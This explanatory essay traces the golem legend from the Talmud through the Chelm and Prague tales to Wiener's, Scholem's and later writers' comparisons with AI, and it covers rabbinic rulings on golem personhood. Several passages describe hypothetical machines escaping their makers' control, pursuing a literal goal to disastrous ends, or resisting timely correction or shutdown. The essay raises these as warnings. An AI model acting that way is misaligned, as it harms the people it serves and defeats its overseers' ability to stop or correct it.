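# Jewish thought on artificial intelligence: the golem tradition and human uniqueness

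## The golem in Jewish sources

In Jewish legend, a golem is a human-shaped being that people make from earth and bring to life with Hebrew letters or names of God. By the early eighteenth century, rabbis were discussing its standing in halakha, the religious law that Jews have developed from the Bible and the Talmud through later rulings. The Talmud is the central collection of rabbinic law and story, which took its final form around the sixth century. Jewish writers have also compared the golem with the computer since the 1960s. The legal discussions and the computer comparisons both draw on a small body of texts. *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, a New Atlantis essay on the legend's use in bioethics, describes the golem's role as small even within Jewish mysticism, and the medieval accounts are few, short and obscure. The story most people know, about a clay giant who defends the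 Jews of Prague, is barely more than a century old.

### The word before the legend

The word *golem* appears once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139:16. The psalmist praises God for making him, recalls taking shape in a hidden place, and says that God's eyes saw *galmi*, "my golem". Sefaria's *The Golem*, a collection of sources in an online library of Jewish texts, translates this as "my unformed limbs"; other translators prefer "shapeless mass" or "embryo". The golem in this verse is the speaker himself before God had finished making him, and no magic is involved.

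The early rabbis also used the word as an insult. The Mishnah, the law collection at the core of the Talmud, lists seven marks of a wise man and adds that a golem shows the opposite of each. Posen Library's *The Numerical Sayings* translates the word as "clod". The wise man lets his superiors speak first, does not interrupt, answers to the point and admits what he has not heard. All seven marks concern conduct in conversation, so this golem can talk, but he is uncultivated and does it badly.

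Other rabbis applied the psalm to Adam. In one Talmudic account of Adam's first day (Sanhedrin 38b), God gathers his dust in the first hour, makes him a golem in the second, stretches out his limbs in the third and casts a soul into him in the fourth. By the sixth hour Adam is naming the animals. A golem in this sense is a body that does not yet have a soul, and the order follows Genesis 2:7, where God shapes the man from dust and then breathes life into him. In Genesis 1:27, God also creates humans in the "image of God" (*tzelem elohim* in Hebrew). Jewish writers cite this verse most often when they explain what sets people apart, though they disagree about what the image is.

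In *Golems and God*, Moshe Idel identifies naming as a further step in the biblical story. God names Adam, and Adam then names the animals, which Idel reads as a small imitation of God that never becomes rivalry. Later writers were less sure that such imitation would stop short of rivalry.

### Rava's man

The story from which later golem legends derive (Sanhedrin 65b) does not contain the word "golem." It begins with a claim by Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, that the righteous could create a world if they wished. Rava cites Isaiah 59:2, where the prophet tells his hearers that their sins have separated them from God. The reasoning seems to be that sin keeps people from God's power to create, so a person free of sin might share it.

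Rava then makes a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. When the man doesn't answer him, Zeira works out where he came from and orders him to return to his dust. The text next describes two more rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, who study a "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve, produce a calf and eat it.

The story leaves out how Rava made the man, why he sent him to Zeira, and why Zeira destroyed him, and nobody in it blames Rava for the attempt. The meaning of Zeira's one remark is also uncertain. Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) translates it as "You were created by one of our colleagues." Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, an encyclopedia entry by Gershom Scholem, the leading twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, translates it as a question, "Are you one of the companions?" Idel takes the "companions" to be magicians. Zeira might therefore be recognising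 the work of a fellow scholar or of a sorcerer. On any of these readings, he can tell that the man is artificial because the man does not speak.

### The Book of Creation as a method

A short, cryptic work called *Sefer Yetzirah*, "Book of Creation", survives. Hanina and Oshaya may not have had the same book, since another version of the passage has them studying *Hilkhot Yetzirah*, "rules of creation", and scholars disagree sharply about when and where the surviving text originated. Peter Schäfer, in *Golem Variations*, describes that text as God's blueprint for the world. Its materials are the numbers from one to ten and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, among which the four letters of God's name, YHWH, have special force. God engraves, weighs, exchanges and combines the letters to form every creature. Because the letters are the elements of things as well as the means of naming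 them, someone who knew the right combinations could in principle do what God did, and at the end of the book Abraham does. Medieval readers supplied instructions for making a man, which the book does not contain.

The oldest medieval story of this kind, which Idel dates to between the eighth and eleventh centuries, is also a warning. Ben Sira, in legend the son of the prophet Jeremiah, wants to study *Sefer Yetzirah* alone. A heavenly voice tells him that two are better than one, so he goes to his father. They study together for three years, and a man comes into being before them with the Hebrew words for "the Lord God is truth" on his forehead. The man uses a knife to scrape away the first letter, aleph, of *emet* ("truth"), leaving *met* ("dead"), so that the inscription says God is dead.

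When Jeremiah asks why he did this, the created man answers with a parable. Everyone honoured a builder of unmatched skill until others learned his craft, and then the people deserted him for the newcomers. Likewise, he says, God made humans in his image, but if humans now make a man, people will say that the man's two makers are the only gods. He tells them to reverse the combinations of letters, and when they do, he turns to dust. In one thirteenth-century version, Jeremiah himself concludes that one should study these matters to learn the Creator's power, but not practise them.

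According to Idel, the danger lay in how the public would interpret the achievement, since neither scholar meant to compete with God. He also suspects that the objection came from outside Judaism. In an Arabic book on magic and agriculture, circulating by the tenth century, a sorcerer makes a man who can neither speak nor think, and a king forbids him to make another in case it corrupts the faith of the masses. The close parallel shows that the idea was available, but not that the Jewish author borrowed it.

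The Hasidei Ashkenaz, a circle of Jewish pietists in twelfth- and thirteenth-century Germany, left practical instructions for making a golem. Scholem credits them with the first use of "golem" as the fixed name for an artificial man. Eleazar of Worms (c. 1165–c. 1230), one of their leading scholars, gave a procedure in his commentary on *Sefer Yetzirah*. Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem* reproduces the procedure in English. Students must purify themselves, put on white clothes and work in groups of two or three. They take soil from a mountain place that no one has ploughed, knead it with "living water", shape a body and then recite.

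*Sefer Yetzirah* assigns a letter to each limb. According to *Practical Kabbalah*, an introduction to Jewish magical technique, the students work through the limbs separately, and for each one they pair its letter with every other letter of the alphabet, then pair all the letters with one another. Eleazar calls the pairs "gates" and counts 221 of them, although twenty-two letters yield 231. The students then repeat the combinations with each of five vowels, always adding a letter of God's name. The whole recitation would run to many thousands of syllables. Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century mystic, warned that anyone who mispronounced the letter of a limb would find the same limb displaced in his own body.

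Scholem found no early source that mentions a practical benefit from making a golem, and he understood the rite as an ecstatic experience that marked the end of a long course of study. The participants walked around the figure as if dancing while they combined the letters, and to undo it they walked the other way and recited in reverse. An early twelfth-century retelling of the calf story also discourages practical use, since the two rabbis forget everything they have learned when they want to eat their calf. Unlike Scholem, Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* treats the rites as concrete attempts to make a creature, but it also presents the procedure as more important to the mystics than any use. They sought nearness to God by repeating, on a small scale, what God had done.

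### The golem of Chelm

Stories of a golem that works for its maker began to spread among German Jews in the fifteenth century. In 1625 the scholar Joseph Delmedigo reported that the poet Solomon ibn Gabirol had made a woman who waited on him. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he showed them that she was not a complete creature and took her apart into the pieces of wood and hinges he had built her from. Delmedigo added that many such tales were circulating.

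The most important of them concerns Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland, who died in 1583. He was a real person, and in 1564 he joined several distinguished rabbis in a ruling on a woman's right to remarry. People called him *Ba'al Shem*, "master of the Name", a title for someone with secret knowledge of God's names. The evidence that he made a golem is much later. Cathy Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, traces the outline of the modern story to a letter by the Christian German poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674. According to Arnold, Polish Jews make mute clay men to do their housework. Each grows a little every day until it is stronger than the household, and its owners then erase the aleph from *emet*. Rabbi Elijah let his grow too tall, and when he finally brought it down, it fell on him and crushed him.

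Elijah's descendant Jacob Emden (1697–1776), a prominent German rabbi, told a different version of the story, which he had from his father, Tzvi Ashkenazi. Ashkenazi also wrote on whether a golem could count towards a prayer quorum. Emden included the story as an aside in a responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a question of halakha. Shnayer Leiman translates the passage in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*. Elijah saw that the golem kept growing and feared that it would destroy the universe. He pulled out the holy name he had fixed in its forehead, and it fell apart into dust, but while he was doing so it scarred his face.

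In Emden's version the rabbi survives. Emden mentions no housework and does not use the play on *emet* and *met*. His version has the authority of a family tradition, while Arnold wrote as an outsider, at a time when Christian authors commonly presented golem-making as Jewish sorcery. But the family wrote its tradition down more than a century after Elijah's death. It is good evidence of what learned Jews around 1700 believed about their ancestor, but not of what happened in Chelm.

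### How the golem came to Prague

Rabbi Judah Loew ben Bezalel of Prague (d. 1609), known to Jews as the Maharal, is now the most famous golem-maker. Leopold Weisel, a Bohemian Jewish physician and folklorist, published a classic version of his legend in 1847. In it, Loew shapes a servant from clay and brings it to life by placing a *shem*, a written name of God, in its mouth. The golem chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets. Loew takes the name out before each Sabbath, when the golem too must rest, but one Friday he forgets. The golem rages through the streets, tearing down houses and uprooting trees. Loew may not do any work to stop it once the Sabbath has begun, but the congregation of the Altneu synagogue, the oldest in Prague, has not yet ushered the Sabbath in. He runs to the golem and tears the name from its mouth, and the clay crumbles. Weisel adds that the pieces still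 lie in the synagogue's attic.

Nothing connects this tale with the historical Loew. In *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, Leiman reports no mention of a golem in Loew's voluminous writings, the chronicle of his pupil David Gans, Loew's epitaph or a 1745 biography of him. The most telling omission is in a 1780 sermon by Yedidiah Weil, a Talmudist from Prague. Weil set out to show that golems had existed close to his own time, and he named one by Avigdor Kara of Prague (d. 1439) and the one from Chelm, but not Loew's. Leiman concludes that storytellers attached the legend to Loew after 1780 and before 1835; the earliest printed version he knows dates from 1836. Scholem had dated the transfer somewhat earlier, to the second half of the eighteenth century. Weil's sermon favours the later date, since a man raised in Prague would hardly have left out the best local example.

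The idea of the golem as protector of the Jews came later still. I. L. Peretz, a Yiddish author, had a golem guard the ghetto in a short story of 1890. The version that became known worldwide came from Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, who in 1909 published a book of Loew's wonders and passed it off as the work of Loew's son-in-law. James Redfield's *Cooking the Books* (2011) recounts Rosenberg's claim that the only copies of the manuscript had been in a library that had since burned down, but the library never existed. Rosenberg named the golem Yosele and gave it the mission of defeating the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes. Leiman found no evidence that Loew ever had to fight such a charge. Chaim Bloch soon plagiarised the book in German, and the plot of Paul Wegener's silent film *The Golem: How He Came into the World* (1920) largely follows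 Bloch.

Some Orthodox Jews still defend the story as history. In 2009 a rabbinic journal, *Ha-Ma'or*, printed six proofs that Loew had made a golem. One was a letter attributed to Loew and dated 1583, which a rabbi had exposed decades earlier as a forgery based on Rosenberg's book. Another was the remains in the attic, but builders who renovated the attic in 1883 and a film crew that searched it in 1984 found no golem. Redfield criticizes scholars who know better but still present Loew's golem as ancient Jewish teaching on technology. He compares this to citing King Arthur as evidence for British governance.

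### Speech, service and control

Later writers who compare machines to the golem usually focus on its inability to speak, the work it does, or the loss of control over it. These features have separate histories, and few sources contain all three.

Muteness is the oldest, since it goes back to Rava's man. Medieval and early modern mystics explained it by what a human maker cannot give. Joseph Ashkenazi wrote that a person can give a golem a living soul (*nefesh hayyah*) by the power of speech, but that the higher soul (*neshamah*) comes only from God's speech. Moses Cordovero, a sixteenth-century mystic, granted the golem only "vitality" and no soul. Several authors inferred that a creature without an intellectual soul could not talk. Others disagreed, and the man created by Jeremiah and Ben Sira out-argues them both. Some mute golems can still understand. The golem in the 1808 retelling of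 the Chelm story by Jakob Grimm, the German collector of folktales, cannot speak but understands orders. Rosenberg's golem finds other ways to communicate and reasons well enough, if rather literally.

The golem becomes a servant in tales from the fifteenth century onward. Weisel described the advantages of such servants, who do not eat or drink, need no wages, work tirelessly and do not answer back. He also explained the legend mechanically, and Gelbin quotes his description of Loew as "a skilled mechanic who made himself an automaton". A Jewish author was therefore already treating the golem as a machine by the mid-nineteenth century.

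The theme of losing control of the golem comes from the Chelm story, and the cause differs between tellings. In the Chelm story the golem becomes dangerous as it grows, and its maker acts late. In the Prague story the golem causes no trouble until Loew forgets a routine precaution. Rosenberg's book only hints at the theme. Wegener's film and H. Leivick's play *The Golem* (1921) helped fix the rampaging golem in the modern imagination. The New Atlantis contrasts the golem stories with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* on the ground that the golem's maker eventually subdues it. That is true of the rabbis in Emden's and Weisel's versions. Arnold's rabbi also stops his golem, but dies underneath it.

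## Norbert Wiener, Gershom Scholem and the golem as a model of the learning machine

Writers who compare the golem with the computer often begin with Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician of Jewish descent who founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener discussed three subjects in cybernetics that seemed to him to touch on religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce, and the division of work between machines and people. He wanted to use limited analogies from engineering to clarify religious questions a little, not to write theology, and he admitted that he would have to force the religious material to fit.

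Wiener also refused to argue in absolutes, and much of what he said about creators depends on that. He thought that people who call God omnipotent or omniscient are expressing reverence and loosely asserting that God has very great power and knowledge.

### The program that beat its maker

In discussing learning machines, Wiener asked whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game against his own creature. He took the question from the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which the Devil plays a game against God for human souls. In orthodox Jewish and Christian belief, the Devil is one of God's creatures. It would be foolish to play against an omnipotent opponent, but if the contest is real, God might lose to a being that got all its powers from him.

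Wiener's evidence was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that Arthur Samuel of IBM had described in 1959. In Wiener's general account, such a program gives every legal move a score, which he called a "figure of merit", and plays the move with the highest score. The score is a weighted combination of features that experienced players value, such as command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces. If the weights never change, the program's style of play is fixed, and a trick that beats it once will beat it every time.

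A learning program also keeps a record of its past games and uses the results to judge the weights themselves. Wiener mentioned two possible settings for command, mobility and pieces, 9:4:4 and 10:3:2. Suppose that the program simply adds up the weighted features. Move A rates 3 for command, 2 for mobility and 2 for pieces, and move B rates 2, 4 and 3. (These ratings are invented values, for illustration only.)

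| Weights | Move A (3, 2, 2) | Move B (2, 4, 3) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:4:4 | 27 + 8 + 8 = 43 | 18 + 16 + 12 = 46 | B |
| 10:3:2 | 30 + 6 + 4 = 40 | 20 + 12 + 6 = 38 | A |

The board position is the same in both rows, and nobody has told the program which move to prefer, but the new weights reverse its choice. Over many games, Wiener wrote, such a machine keeps transforming itself into a different machine. Part of its style comes from the opponents it has played.

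After a day or so of practice, Samuel's program beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. By his own account he was no expert, and with further study he got ahead of it again. Wiener still thought the period of defeat was significant. He expected the objection that all the program's intelligence came from its designer. He answered that this was true in one sense, but that a designer who had foreseen all the program's new habits would have had no trouble beating it. The maker of a learning machine can therefore play a real game against it and lose.

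Wiener's argument applies only to makers with limited powers. He conceded that checkers and chess would already be solved for an omniscient being, as tic-tac-toe is for people, so playing them would not be a real contest. Someone who believes God is strictly omniscient can therefore accept everything Wiener wrote about Samuel but deny that it applies to God. The argument is stronger for golem-makers, whose powers are limited in every version of the legend. Like Samuel, Elijah of Chelm failed to foresee how his creation would develop, although his golem grew in size, not skill.

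### Copying what a machine does

Wiener's second subject was the image of God. In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image, and parents do something similar. People readily assume that machines cannot. Wiener distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like its original, from an "operative image", which performs the original's functions whatever it looks like. In the Greek myth, Pygmalion's statue is only a pictorial image of his ideal woman until the gods bring it to life.

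Wiener sketched a way to copy the function of an electrical device without knowing what is inside it. An engineer feeds the same random current into the unknown device and a set of known ones. He multiplies the unknown device's output by that of each known device and averages the product over time. Each average gives the amount of that known device to include in the copy, and the combination behaves like the original. Wiener offered this as proof that machines can reproduce, but warned against taking it too seriously as a model of biology or divine creation. He added that the copies would contain small errors and could themselves be copied, so machines could also have heredity and variation.

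Wiener's idea that machines could reproduce through operative images is far from the golem tradition. The medieval instructions begin with a human body, which an operative image does not need. The New Atlantis also notes that the golem can procreate in only a tiny fraction of the stories.

### What was asked and what was meant

Wiener's main warning belongs to his third subject, and he took it from W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". An English couple have a dried paw that grants its owner three wishes, and they ask it for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that he has died in an accident and that the company will give them £200. They wish for their son's return, hear his ghost knocking at the door, and use the last wish to send it away.

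Magic in such tales grants, in Wiener's words, "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected automation to be just as literal, especially when machines learn, because a learning machine improves only by the criterion someone has given it. That criterion is clear in checkers, where nobody doubts who has won, but not in war. If programmers define victory by the conventions of a war game and leave out the survival of their own side, the machine will pursue victory even if that side perishes. Wiener knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or the Soviet Union was considering using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

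People usually avoid the worst results of their wishes by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and changing course if it looks wrong. In this process, Wiener wrote, "the feedback goes through us". If the whole feedback loop is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, nobody can turn back. Wiener would have hated to ride in the first trial of a car under photoelectric control unless it had a handle with which he could take over. He also did not think that "failsafe" devices were enough. An engineer can design a pump to break down harmlessly because he understands the danger, but he cannot do the same for a danger that no one has yet recognised.

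The older golem stories fit the point about feedback better than they fit the monkey's paw. In Leopold Weisel's Prague tale of 1847, Rabbi Loew can stop his golem because he can still reach it. In the Chelm story, Rabbi Elijah watches his golem grow and comes to harm because he waited. Neither golem causes trouble by taking an order too literally.

Wiener wanted people and machines to share the work according to what each does well. Machines are faster and more uniform, but the brain can work with vague ideas, as it does in poetry and painting, that a computer of his day would have rejected as formless. He thought any sensible person would treat human purposes as paramount. In translation, for example, a machine could offer many versions of each sentence and leave an expert to choose, although he allowed that the machine might eventually need only an occasional refresher course. He thought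 a diagnostic machine should help the doctor rather than complete the diagnosis alone.

Wiener did not condemn making automata, and he called their study "a legitimate phase of human curiosity". For him, the sin lay in using them for base ends, such as personal profit or nuclear war, which he called sorcery or simony, the sale of church offices and powers. He saw another bad motive in people he called gadget worshippers, who want to escape responsibility for a dreadful decision by handing it to a device. He compared them to castaways who draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat. Gadget worshippers also like a subordinate that never talks back, an advantage Weisel had listed in his golem tale.

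The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because Wiener shows little knowledge of Jewish sources. Apart from the title, his text names the golem only twice. In a passage on sorcery, he repeats as history the story that Rabbi Loew convinced Emperor Rudolf that he could bring clay to life. Storytellers linked the golem to Loew long after both men had died. At the end, Wiener explains his title by calling the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem". Most of his religious examples are Christian, including the Black Mass and Simon Magus, who tried to buy miraculous powers from Saint Peter.

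Later writers have sometimes read more into Wiener's title than his text supports. Sherwin (2007), in *Golems in the Biotech Century*, credits Wiener with the view that the golem legend anticipated the problem of the relation between people and machines. Wiener did call this relation one of the great problems of the future, but he did not argue that the legend anticipated it.

### Scholem's speech at Rehovot

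Gershom Scholem, a scholar who knew the sources, took up the comparison a year later. In 1963 the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot had completed a successor to WEIZAC, Israel's first computer. Scholem suggested that Chaim Pekeris, who had led the WEIZAC project, name the new machine Golem Aleph, or "Golem One". According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and justify the name. Scholem did so on 17 June 1965.

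After telling the Prague story, Scholem compared the old golem with the new one. The twenty-two Hebrew letters, combined into the name of God, had brought the old golem to life, while the new one needed only two symbols, zero and one. Scholem said that the old kabbalists, the Jewish mystics, would have welcomed the simplification. Both golems also ran on energy, from the divine name in Prague and from electricity in Rehovot. Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, an excerpt from a 2025 book by the attorney Michael Rosen, quotes further passages in which Scholem described the making of a golem as an affirmation of human creative power. He also credited Wiener and John von Neumann, another founder of modern computing, with "the magic that has produced the modern Golem".

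Scholem then described how the computer differed from the golem of Prague. It lacked the golem's handsome human form, though he hoped to find out in time what spiritual beauties it contained. The old golem had grown, whereas he expected computers to shrink. He doubted that the old golem could correct its mistakes, but the new one seemed able "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself", and he congratulated the modern kabbalists on doing better than the ancient ones.

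Of these differences, learning matters most to Wiener's argument. In his terms, a golem that cannot correct itself is like the checkers program with fixed weights. Once its maker has learned its habits, that knowledge stays accurate, whereas knowledge of a machine that revises itself goes out of date. Scholem presented learning as an achievement, but he also warned that a golem under its maker's control "may have a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control".

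Scholem ended by complaining that the Weizmann Institute had never funded his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic and had preferred applied mathematics "and its sinister possibilities". He resigned himself to this and told the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". The speech was partly a joke, and it would be a mistake to read it as a considered Jewish position on computers. The golem in it was the servant of later folklore. The comparison does not follow from Scholem's research on the medieval rite, whose purpose he called "purely psychic", according to Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*.

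### Alignment and liability

The novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer made the comparison seriously. Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, traces it from Wiener and Scholem to Singer's 1984 statement that "we are living in an epoch of golem-making". Singer said this because people could now give machines qualities that God had given to the human brain. In his novel *The Golem*, he blames misuse. According to *Digital Golem, Modern Fears* (2026), the novel's rabbi makes a golem to defend the Jews against the blood libel, but his wife persuades him to have it dig up treasure for the poor, and it then grows out of control. Even a charitable purpose leads to disaster in the novel, whereas the sin in Wiener's account requires a base one.

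More recent writers connect the golem with the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Baroff, a rabbi, points out in *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* that some golems took their instructions too literally because they had no sense of context, and asks whether people could correct such an AI system in time, or turn it off. This is close to Wiener's warning, but Wiener took his example from Jacobs. The literal-minded golem is a late development, which appears in Yudl Rosenberg's book of 1909 but not in the Talmud or the medieval instructions for making a golem.

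Dauber (2023), in *Three Golems I Have Known*, reads older texts as accounts of programming, including a thirteenth-century commentary that prescribes walking around the figure 442 times. In his reading, the Chelm golem received correct instructions, but its maker had not allowed for what amounts to too much computing power. Dauber concludes that technology contains the cause of its own failure, because nobody can make a golem without God's name or use that name without losing control. This conclusion depends on a theological premise about the name, and nothing about electricity gives a comparable reason to expect failure. Dauber also calls Rabbi Zeira's meeting with the silent man a Talmudic Turing test, a reference to the test of whether a machine can converse like a human. Today's chatbots differ most from this oldest golem in that they answer fluently.

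Sherwin, a professor of Jewish philosophy, used the golem to discuss who is responsible for what an artificial agent does. His main case was the business corporation, which Anglo-American law defines as an artificial person. American courts have given corporations protections that once belonged only to natural persons, and in Sherwin's view this has helped them escape punishment for their crimes. Since most rabbinic authorities deny a golem human status, he would deny it to corporations too. According to The New Atlantis, his book *Golems Among Us* (2004) concludes that Jewish law would treat a company as a partnership, so its owners and managers could be directly responsible for its wrongs. Sherwin also counted robots and computers as golems. He inferred from the golem's inability to reproduce that people should not make what they cannot control, a rule that would be hard to reconcile with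 Wiener's self-copying machines.

When the inventor Stephen Thaler applied for Israeli patents in the name of his AI system, DABUS, the patent office asked Michael Vigoda, head of the Jewish Law Division at the Ministry of Justice, for an opinion. According to Rosen, in *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks*, Vigoda compared AI with fruit, pigeons, honey, fish, servants, dividends and interest as Jewish sources treat them. He concluded that whoever creates an AI owns what it produces, and the office rejected the application. That conclusion concerns ownership and does not by itself make creators liable for damage their AI causes. The comparisons Rosen lists do not include the golem, and Jewish property law offered more direct precedents for this practical question about machines.

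### Objections and a rival model

Aharon Wexler, a teacher of Jewish philosophy, writes that rabbinic literature worked through the ethical questions of AI centuries ago. Charles Rubin, in his New Atlantis essay on Sherwin's book, doubts that the older sources can support such broad claims, and he often cannot tell whether Sherwin is drawing his conclusions from the legend or reading them into it. Most traditional golems had no practical use and presented no danger. Writers who read the older texts through the modern story of a servant that runs out of control will find warnings about technology that the older authors did not put there.

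He also checks one of Sherwin's favourite proof texts, a Talmudic line about being God's partner in creation (Shabbat 10a). The line is about a judge who gives a completely true verdict, and it says only that Scripture regards him as if he had become God's partner. The comparison rests on the judge's discernment, and the passage has no obvious connection with technology.

Sherwin concedes part of this in his own history of the legend. He agrees that the early golems had no practical purpose, and he considers the uncontrollable monster of the mid-twentieth century closer to Frankenstein's creature than to any Jewish golem. He places the golem of Chelm and Prague between the two. This golem is useful but risky, and its maker can always stop it. Sherwin bases most of his advice about control on this version. This is a fair defence of the golem as a modern Jewish story, but it does not make the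 story an ancient teaching. Rubin still finds a lesson in the older texts, that great power calls for equally great discipline. He observes that Sherwin has no plan for scientists and engineers to study in a yeshiva, a Talmudic academy, before they start work.

Gil Student, a rabbi who edits the website Torah Musings, objects from within legal scholarship. In The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), he complains that much Jewish discussion of AI begins, and often ends, with the legal status of a golem. He points out that a golem is a physical body made by mystical means, whereas AI is code. No living person has seen a golem, and the rabbis who discussed it relied on stories that readers need not take literally. He does not think their arguments meet the normal standards of Jewish law. Yet he ends by defending the analogy as incomplete but useful for raising the right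 questions, such as whether people could lie to or steal from beings that fitted no legal category. As a thought experiment, the golem does not need a long history or a real example, so Rubin's objections do little to weaken it.

Vudka, who works in film studies, gives a different reason for taking the legend seriously. The stories people tell about AI influence how engineers build it and how governments regulate it, so a legend can have effects even if it is a poor guide to the technology. It is therefore also important to describe the legend accurately, and Vudka's statement that in most stories the golem breaks away from its masters and wreaks havoc is true of popular modern versions but not of the tradition as a whole.

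Rosen keeps the golem as a model of AI but adds another figure from Jewish folklore, the dybbuk, a spirit that possesses a person. He says some people see AI as an independent agent, while others see it as an automaton that reflects the people behind it. The golem resembles the independent agent because it carries out its orders by itself, whereas the dybbuk brings out something already present in its host. Rosen relies on the psychologist Yoram Bilu, who studied records of exorcisms. In Bilu's account, the spirit voiced desires that the community forbade, the exorcism cured the individual, and the episode strengthened the community's rules. By analogy, people can see their own prejudices in a biased AI system and have a chance to correct them. The dybbuk also has a benevolent counterpart, the maggid, which inspires scholars.

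The dybbuk is a better model than the golem for a system that has absorbed human prejudice, because a golem is made of clay and starts with no human opinions. But it is a poor model for liability, because a dybbuk has no maker to hold responsible. Rosen returns to the golem for practical advice. In the Washington Examiner excerpt, he recommends voluntary guidelines for AI companies and a "kill switch" for use in a catastrophe. The legends offer a precedent for the switch, since a rabbi can stop a golem by removing the holy name or erasing a letter. But Wiener's doubt about failsafe devices also applies to kill switches, because someone has to recognise the danger early enough to use one.

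## Whether an artificial being would be a person, and whether making one is allowed

Rabbis have asked two legal questions about golems. One is whether a golem would be a person, meaning here a being whose killing would be murder and who can hold rights or duties. The other is whether anyone may make one. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. For example, Jewish law treats the child of a forbidden union as a full person, and the Talmud allows people to make a calf, which is not a person.

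### Hakham Tzvi's responsum

The classic discussion of personhood is a short responsum, number 93 in the collection of Tzvi Ashkenazi (c. 1656–1718), known as Hakham Tzvi, the father of Jacob Emden. He asks whether a man made with *Sefer Yetzirah* can count in a minyan, the quorum of ten Jewish adults (ten men in Orthodox practice) needed for communal prayer. His examples are Rava's man and the golem of Chelm. A class handout on Sefaria includes the text in Hebrew and English.

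The requirement that God be sanctified "among the children of Israel" counts against the golem, which has no Israelite parents. But the Talmud teaches that someone who raises an orphan is like a parent who gave birth to the child. The Bible calls five boys the sons of Michal, King Saul's daughter, although her sister Merav bore them and Michal raised them. Hakham Tzvi reasoned that the works of the righteous might likewise count as their offspring, in which case a righteous Jew's golem would belong to Israel.

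He settled the matter by asking why Rabbi Zeira destroyed Rava's man. His argument has four steps:

1. Zeira told the man to return to his dust, and so killed him.
2. This was not murder. Genesis 9:6 condemns whoever sheds the blood of man, and the Hebrew for the next phrase, "by man", can also mean "inside man". Hakham Tzvi therefore limited the verse to a human formed inside a human, as a fetus is in its mother's womb.
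3. Zeira would still not have destroyed a man who was useful, and a man who could complete a minyan would be useful.
4. Rava's man therefore could not have counted, and no golem can.

The reading of Genesis only clears Zeira of murder. The ruling depends on the assumption that Zeira would not waste anything useful, and Hakham Tzvi never explains what the golem lacks. Grossman (2024) points out in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology* that the golem might fail to qualify because it is not Jewish or because it is not human. In a later addition, Hakham Tzvi cited Moses Cordovero's view that Rava's man had life but no soul, which suggests the second reason. Gershon Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, and Asher Weiss, a prominent Israeli authority today, both said they knew of no earlier source for Hakham Tzvi's reading of Genesis.

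Rabbi Zadok of Lublin (1823–1900), another Hasidic leader, attacked the third step. He argued that Zeira might have feared the man would grow and become harmful, as the golem of Chelm did, until even his maker could not safely return him to dust. Haim Yosef David Azulai had suggested the same in the eighteenth century. Zadok concluded that people should make such a being only for a particular need and destroy it straight afterwards. If he is right, Zeira had reason to destroy even a man who could have completed a minyan, and his act proves nothing about the man's status. But if the golem was human, this explanation means that Zeira killed him for harm he had not yet done, and a possible danger would not ordinarily justify killing a person.

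### Four views of the golem's status

In a 1998 article on cloning, which the Sefaria handout quotes, the Orthodox legal scholar J. David Bleich distinguished four positions on what a golem is.

Emden, and possibly his father, Hakham Tzvi, gave the golem the status of an animal. Jewish law regards a person who hears but cannot speak as mentally competent, so Emden had to explain how the man Rava created, who could not speak, could follow an order to go to Zeira. He answered that if the man had been able to hear, he would also have been able to talk. The man must therefore have followed gestures, like a dog trained to fetch, and had "no intelligence at all". Bleich is right to be cautious about attributing this view to Hakham Tzvi, since Grossman thinks Hakham Tzvi assumed that the golem was human and considered that it might even be a Jew.

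Bleich reads Zadok as holding that the golem was human in every sense. Rava made it as an adult, so it presumably had an adult's reason, and it was mute only because it lacked the divine portion from which speech comes. Grossman reads the same passage as giving the golem the status of a non-Jewish human. In his account, Zadok added that even a Jewish golem could not count in a minyan, because a being with no soul to reward or punish has no commandments to keep. Both readings separate being human from having religious duties. Zadok's argument also shows a danger in ranking beings by their souls, since he thought that non-Jews lacked the higher soul too and compared their talk to "the chirping of birds". He wrote all this in a journal of his dreams, so it has less authority than a formal ruling.

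Samuel Eidels (1555–1631), a leading commentator on the Talmud, and Leiner both treated speech as decisive. Eidels identified speech with the *neshamah*, the higher soul, which Rava could not supply. Leiner thought that a person entirely free of sin could make a man no different from one God had made, who would count in a minyan and be human "for all matters". In his view, Rava was very righteous but had not reached that level, so he produced a beast in human form, which Zeira was free to kill.

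Joseph Rosen (1858–1936), an eastern European Talmudist, held that a golem did not even have the status of a living creature, because it came into being by miracle. About three centuries earlier, Isaiah Horowitz had used similar reasoning to defend Joseph's brothers in Genesis. According to rabbinic tradition, Joseph accused them of eating flesh from a live animal and of lewd conduct. Horowitz suggested that they had made both the animal and a woman with *Sefer Yetzirah*, so they had broken no law.

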